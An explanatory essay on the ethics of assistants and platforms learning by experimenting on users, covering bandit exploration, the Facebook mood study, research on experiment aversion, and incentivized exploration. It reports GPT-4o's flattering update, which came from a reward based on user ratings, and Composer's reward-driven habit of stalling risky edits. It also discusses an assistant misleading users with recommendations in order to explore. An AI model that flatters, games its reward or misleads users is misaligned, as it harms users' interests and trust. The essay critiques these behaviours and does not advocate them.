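An early draft of the guidelines also advised designers to explore in moderation. Amershi and colleagues dropped this advice after reviewing 13 products and finding few or no examples of it. The reviewers looked at the products as users would, and users can rarely tell an exploratory suggestion from an ordinary one.

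## Is it fair to learn by experimenting on users?

When a developer sends one request in a thousand to an untested scheduling tool, that user's meeting is at risk, and most of the benefit goes to people who ask later. The developer also gains a better product to sell. Medical trials involve the same trade, but patients have agreed to take part and an independent committee watches the results, protections that an assistant's users usually lack.

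### Experiments that nobody plans in detail

Bird and colleagues raised this problem in 2016 about systems that experiment on their own. In an ordinary product test, an employee picks two versions and decides how many people will see each. With a bandit algorithm, the employee sets the rule, and the algorithm selects what to try on each user, perhaps thousands of times a day.

Bird and colleagues apply three principles from medical research ethics. Respect for persons means protecting users' autonomy, beneficence means keeping the risk to them low, and justice means distributing the risk fairly.

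Autonomy is the hardest to protect, because nobody can say in advance exactly what the algorithm will try. A user could agree to a range of trials, such as trying any connected calendar tool for meetings without outside guests, but not to each trial individually.

Fair distribution can mean an equal chance of a trial or an equal number of trials. If the developer picks one request in a thousand at random, someone who makes ten requests a week gets a trial about once every two years. All users who make that many requests have the same chance, but only about 40% of them get at least one trial in any one year. An algorithm that explores where its estimates are most uncertain doesn't give people equal chances, since it may pick users with unusual requests more often.

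*Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021) says that adaptive experiments need the same protections as ordinary randomized ones, including informed consent and a favourable balance of risk and benefit for every option.

Experimenting on users also raises the question of who is responsible when a trial fails. If the scheduling tool deletes the documents, the user can't tell whether the assistant chose the tool because it suited this meeting or because it wanted to learn about the tool. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor calls generative AI an extreme case of unregulated experimentation. She objects that much current regulation makes individuals responsible for safety even though they are the subjects of the experiment.

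### The Facebook experiment

The best-known dispute about testing on users concerns a study by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) of whether emotions spread through Facebook. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive posts from some users' news feeds and some negative posts from others'. The experiment involved 689,003 people. Those who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

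The researchers treated acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. After a public outcry, the journal's editor noted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

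The measured harm was too small to explain the anger. People may have objected to the lack of consent, to a company trying to alter their mood, or to experiments as such. A developer needs to know which objection people had, because each would require a different remedy.

### Do people object to experiments as such?

Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, asked people to judge short stories. In one, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a checklist that may prevent deadly infections. The director prints it on every doctor's badge, hangs it on a poster in every room, or runs an experiment that randomly assigns patients to one or the other. Each participant read only one version. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the appropriateness of the badge 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

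The pattern recurred across most of 16 studies with 5,873 people, and health professionals reacted much as other people did. In four of the experiments, the researchers also classified people's comments. They found that 18% of people who judged a randomized test complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1% of people who judged a policy made that complaint, although the description of the policy didn't mention consent either.

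Meyer and colleagues argue that an untested policy is also an experiment, but one without a comparison group. For example, suppose a developer moves 100,000 requests to the scheduling tool without testing it, and it turns out to be the bad version, which succeeds 40% of the time, compared with 70% for emails. That loses 30,000 successes, whereas a test on 1,000 requests would have lost 300.

This is a good argument against launching the tool untested, but a weaker one for testing it without consent. The developer could also keep using the emails, which would expose no user to new risk. And if users have consented to neither a test nor a launch, the developer could ask for their consent to both. Meyer and colleagues accept that people can reasonably insist on this.

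Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) dispute this finding in *Experimentation Aversion*. They give the example of a dessert made with either dairy or peanuts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but assigning desserts at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if none of them dislikes experiments. In seven of the original scenarios, they estimated that each person's less preferred policy had an average rating of 3.44, close to the experiment's 3.48. In *Critical condition*, Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn report six studies of their own, in which people accepted a corporate experiment whenever they accepted every policy in it.

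Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) removed the dessert problem in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* by having each of 1,955 people rate both policies and the experiment.

| Scenario | Rated the experiment below both policies | Ranked it best | Ranked it worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital checklist | 37% | 37% | 46% |
| Blood pressure drugs | 40% | 59% | 37% |
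| Genetic testing | 46% | 23% | 55% |
| Retirement plans | 42% | 34% | 49% |
| Self-driving cars | 22% | 42% | 31% |

In every scenario except self-driving cars, people on average rated the experiment lower than the policy they liked less. But opinion was divided, and most people ranked the drug experiment first.

Later work has not settled the matter. Mažar, Elbaek and Mitkidis (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, ran one direct replication and six looser ones with 5,200 people and concluded that the effect doesn't generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the direct replication did reproduce the effect. The looser versions changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which change mattered.

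For *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other people between August 2020 and February 2021 about medical and public health experiments. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both of the options it compared, and 6% to 35% rated it above both. Aversion was weakest for new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because it was clear that experts didn't yet know the answer.

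A sizeable minority therefore seems to dislike experiments as such, but its size depends on the subject and the wording. These studies also compare options that most people find harmless. If a scheduling tool may delete documents, people could object to being the first to use it because of that risk, even if they don't dislike experiments as such.

### Persuading people to explore

Economists start from a different problem, in which people choose for themselves. Slivkins describes how they explore too little because the benefits go mostly to others. According to *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015), research on how to change this began with Kremer, Mansour and Perry in 2014. In their model, a planner can't force anyone to explore, but it has the results of earlier people's choices and can choose what to reveal.

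Suppose an assistant's only job is to advise people at a company on how to move meetings. Email works 80% of the time at three out of four companies and 40% of the time at the fourth, for an average of 70%. The tool works either 90% or 40% of the time, with equal odds, for an average of 65%. The first person uses email. Assume this one case lets the assistant, but nobody else, learn how well email works at that company.

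If email works badly, the assistant recommends the tool to the second person. If email works well, it recommends the tool half the time anyway. Someone who knows this policy and receives the recommendation can work out that there is a 40% chance that email works badly in their company. For them, email's expected success rate is

0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 80% = 64%.

The tool's is 65%, so following the advice is sensible.

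If the assistant had told everyone what it knew, nobody would have tried the tool in a company where email works well. One trial there loses an average of 0.15 successes. But it has a 50% chance of revealing that the tool works 90% of the time, so each later person gains an average of 0.05 successes. The trial produces a net gain if more than three people come later, and in a company of a thousand it gains about 50 successes.

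Whether this is honest depends on what people think a recommendation means. If they know the assistant's policy, it isn't lying to them, and each person does at least as well as they could expect to without the advice. But in 60% of cases where the second person gets this recommendation, the assistant knows that email would probably serve them better. Most users would take "use the tool" to mean that the tool is the best choice for their meeting, so an assistant that relied on this misunderstanding would be misleading them.

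Showing people past results is more open than giving them recommendations. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (2018) studies platforms that show each person a selection of past results. The results shown are all true, but a platform could still mislead people by picking the ones that make the tool look good. It would be fairer to decide which results to show before any of them arrive.

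Secrecy may not work for long either. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) criticises earlier models for assuming that the planner knows everything its users know. If a colleague tells the second person that emails nearly always work, that person will compare 80% with 65% and ignore the assistant's advice.

The planner can also pay people to explore. *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (2018) credits a model of this to Frazier and colleagues. In the example, the company could tell the second person everything and offer compensation worth slightly more than 0.15 of a success, in return for an expected gain of about 50 successes. Even if the bad version also caused a loss worth two successes, a payment worth about 1.15 successes would cover the expected loss. When so many people benefit, the company can easily afford to be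 open and compensate the person who takes the risk, although money won't replace every lost document.

An assistant that picks its own methods can experiment on users without telling or paying them. This makes the ethical problem worse, because users who can refuse can at least turn down trials that look too bad beforehand.

### When one group's data burden another

The burden can also fall on a group. Raghavan and colleagues show in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) that exploration can burden a minority more when an algorithm learns from the minority and majority together than when it learns from the minority alone. This is surprising because, as *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) points out, the extra data speed up learning overall.

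A made-up case shows one way it can happen. A small group of users can move meetings by email or with the tool, while a much larger group can use only email. The algorithm, UCB, picks the method with the higher sum of average and uncertainty margin.

| Data used | Email: average + margin | Tool: average + margin | Choice for the small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small group only (10 email results) | 70 + 20 = 90 | 60 + 25 = 85 | Email |
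| Both groups (1,000 email results) | 70 + 2 = 72 | 60 + 25 = 85 | Tool |

The large group's data reduce the algorithm's uncertainty about email, so the algorithm sends the small group to the tool, which has done worse so far. On its own, the small group would eventually have tried the tool too, but less often. A developer that checks only the average result for all users would probably miss this.

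### When ordinary use teaches enough

Sometimes an assistant can learn without deliberately experimenting on anyone. Suppose the scheduling tool becomes more useful as the number of guests rises, because chasing replies by email takes longer. An assistant that always picks the method that looks best will use email for small meetings and the tool for large ones. Both kinds of request keep arriving, so it keeps learning about both methods. If it underrates the tool, it will still use it for the largest meetings, and the results will correct its estimate.

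Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that with two options, always choosing the one that looks best keeps regret growing about as slowly as any algorithm can, provided users' circumstances vary enough, a condition they call covariate diversity. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) strengthens earlier results of this kind by showing that, under its diversity conditions, this strategy almost matches the best possible average regret on the same problem. Raghavan and colleagues find that the strategy also nearly removes the extra burden on minorities.

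Under these conditions, each user gets what looks best for them and later users still benefit. Bastani and colleagues propose an algorithm, Greedy-First, that starts this way and explores only if the data it collects show that it needs to. In simulations, it explored less and performed better than Thompson sampling and the upper-confidence-bound algorithm.

The proofs assume that a user's circumstances affect the reward in a regular, roughly linear way. A fault that deletes documents only for outside guests would not fit that pattern. The strategy also fails if the tool never looks like the best option for any user, as with the thousand people whose identical requests all make email look better. Recommender systems have highly varied users and still develop feedback loops, so a developer should check that the system is learning enough from ordinary use.

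### Training on what users approve of

AI companies already learn from live users. Cursor trains its Tab model on which code suggestions programmers accept, and it now updates its Composer agent several times a day from their responses.

Acceptance is a fairly good signal for Tab because the programmer can read a suggestion before taking it and usually knows what they were about to write. They may still accept a line with a fault that appears only a week later. Cursor's measure for Composer, whether edits stay in the code, allows more time for such faults to appear. But Composer's habit of asking questions to put off risky edits shows that even a sensible score can reward the wrong behavior when it leaves something out.

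User approval is much less reliable for conversation. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, automated evaluations looked good, and A/B tests suggested that the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

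People probably did like the update, as the A/B test indicated, but the test could not show whether being agreed with was good for them. A programmer can run code to find out whether it works, but someone whose rash plan the assistant praises may not learn for months that the plan was bad. A larger test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the update. Flattery had to be tested for directly, and OpenAI's release checks did not include such a test.

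A user may likewise give the scheduling tool a thumbs-up as soon as the meeting has moved, before anyone looks for the documents. Asking again after the meeting would produce fewer but better ratings.

### What users can refuse in 2026

Developers still often rely on terms of service instead of asking users for consent. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes a system that learns by reinforcement how to respond to suspected abuse on a social network. Its developers did not ask individual users for consent. They argued that people who knew about the study might behave differently, and that volunteers might not resemble everyone else. Reviewers decided that the terms of service were transparent enough. The developers' argument against asking is strong for catching abusers, who would refuse or change their behavior, but much weaker for a scheduling tool, where telling users about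 the trial would hardly affect the result.

In the United States, the federal rules on human research mainly cover work with federal funding or support, and no general federal law requires a company to ask users before an ordinary product test. The European Union's data protection law gives people more control by letting them object when a company uses their personal data on the basis of its own "legitimate interests". The EU's AI Act provides for informed consent to real-world tests of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, before those systems go on the market. An assistant that moves meetings would not normally count as high-risk.

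ChatGPT and Claude have settings that keep a user's conversations out of model training, but these settings don't control what the company may try on the user. Someone who has switched training off can still be in the group that gets the new version, and then faces the same risk as everyone else in that group.
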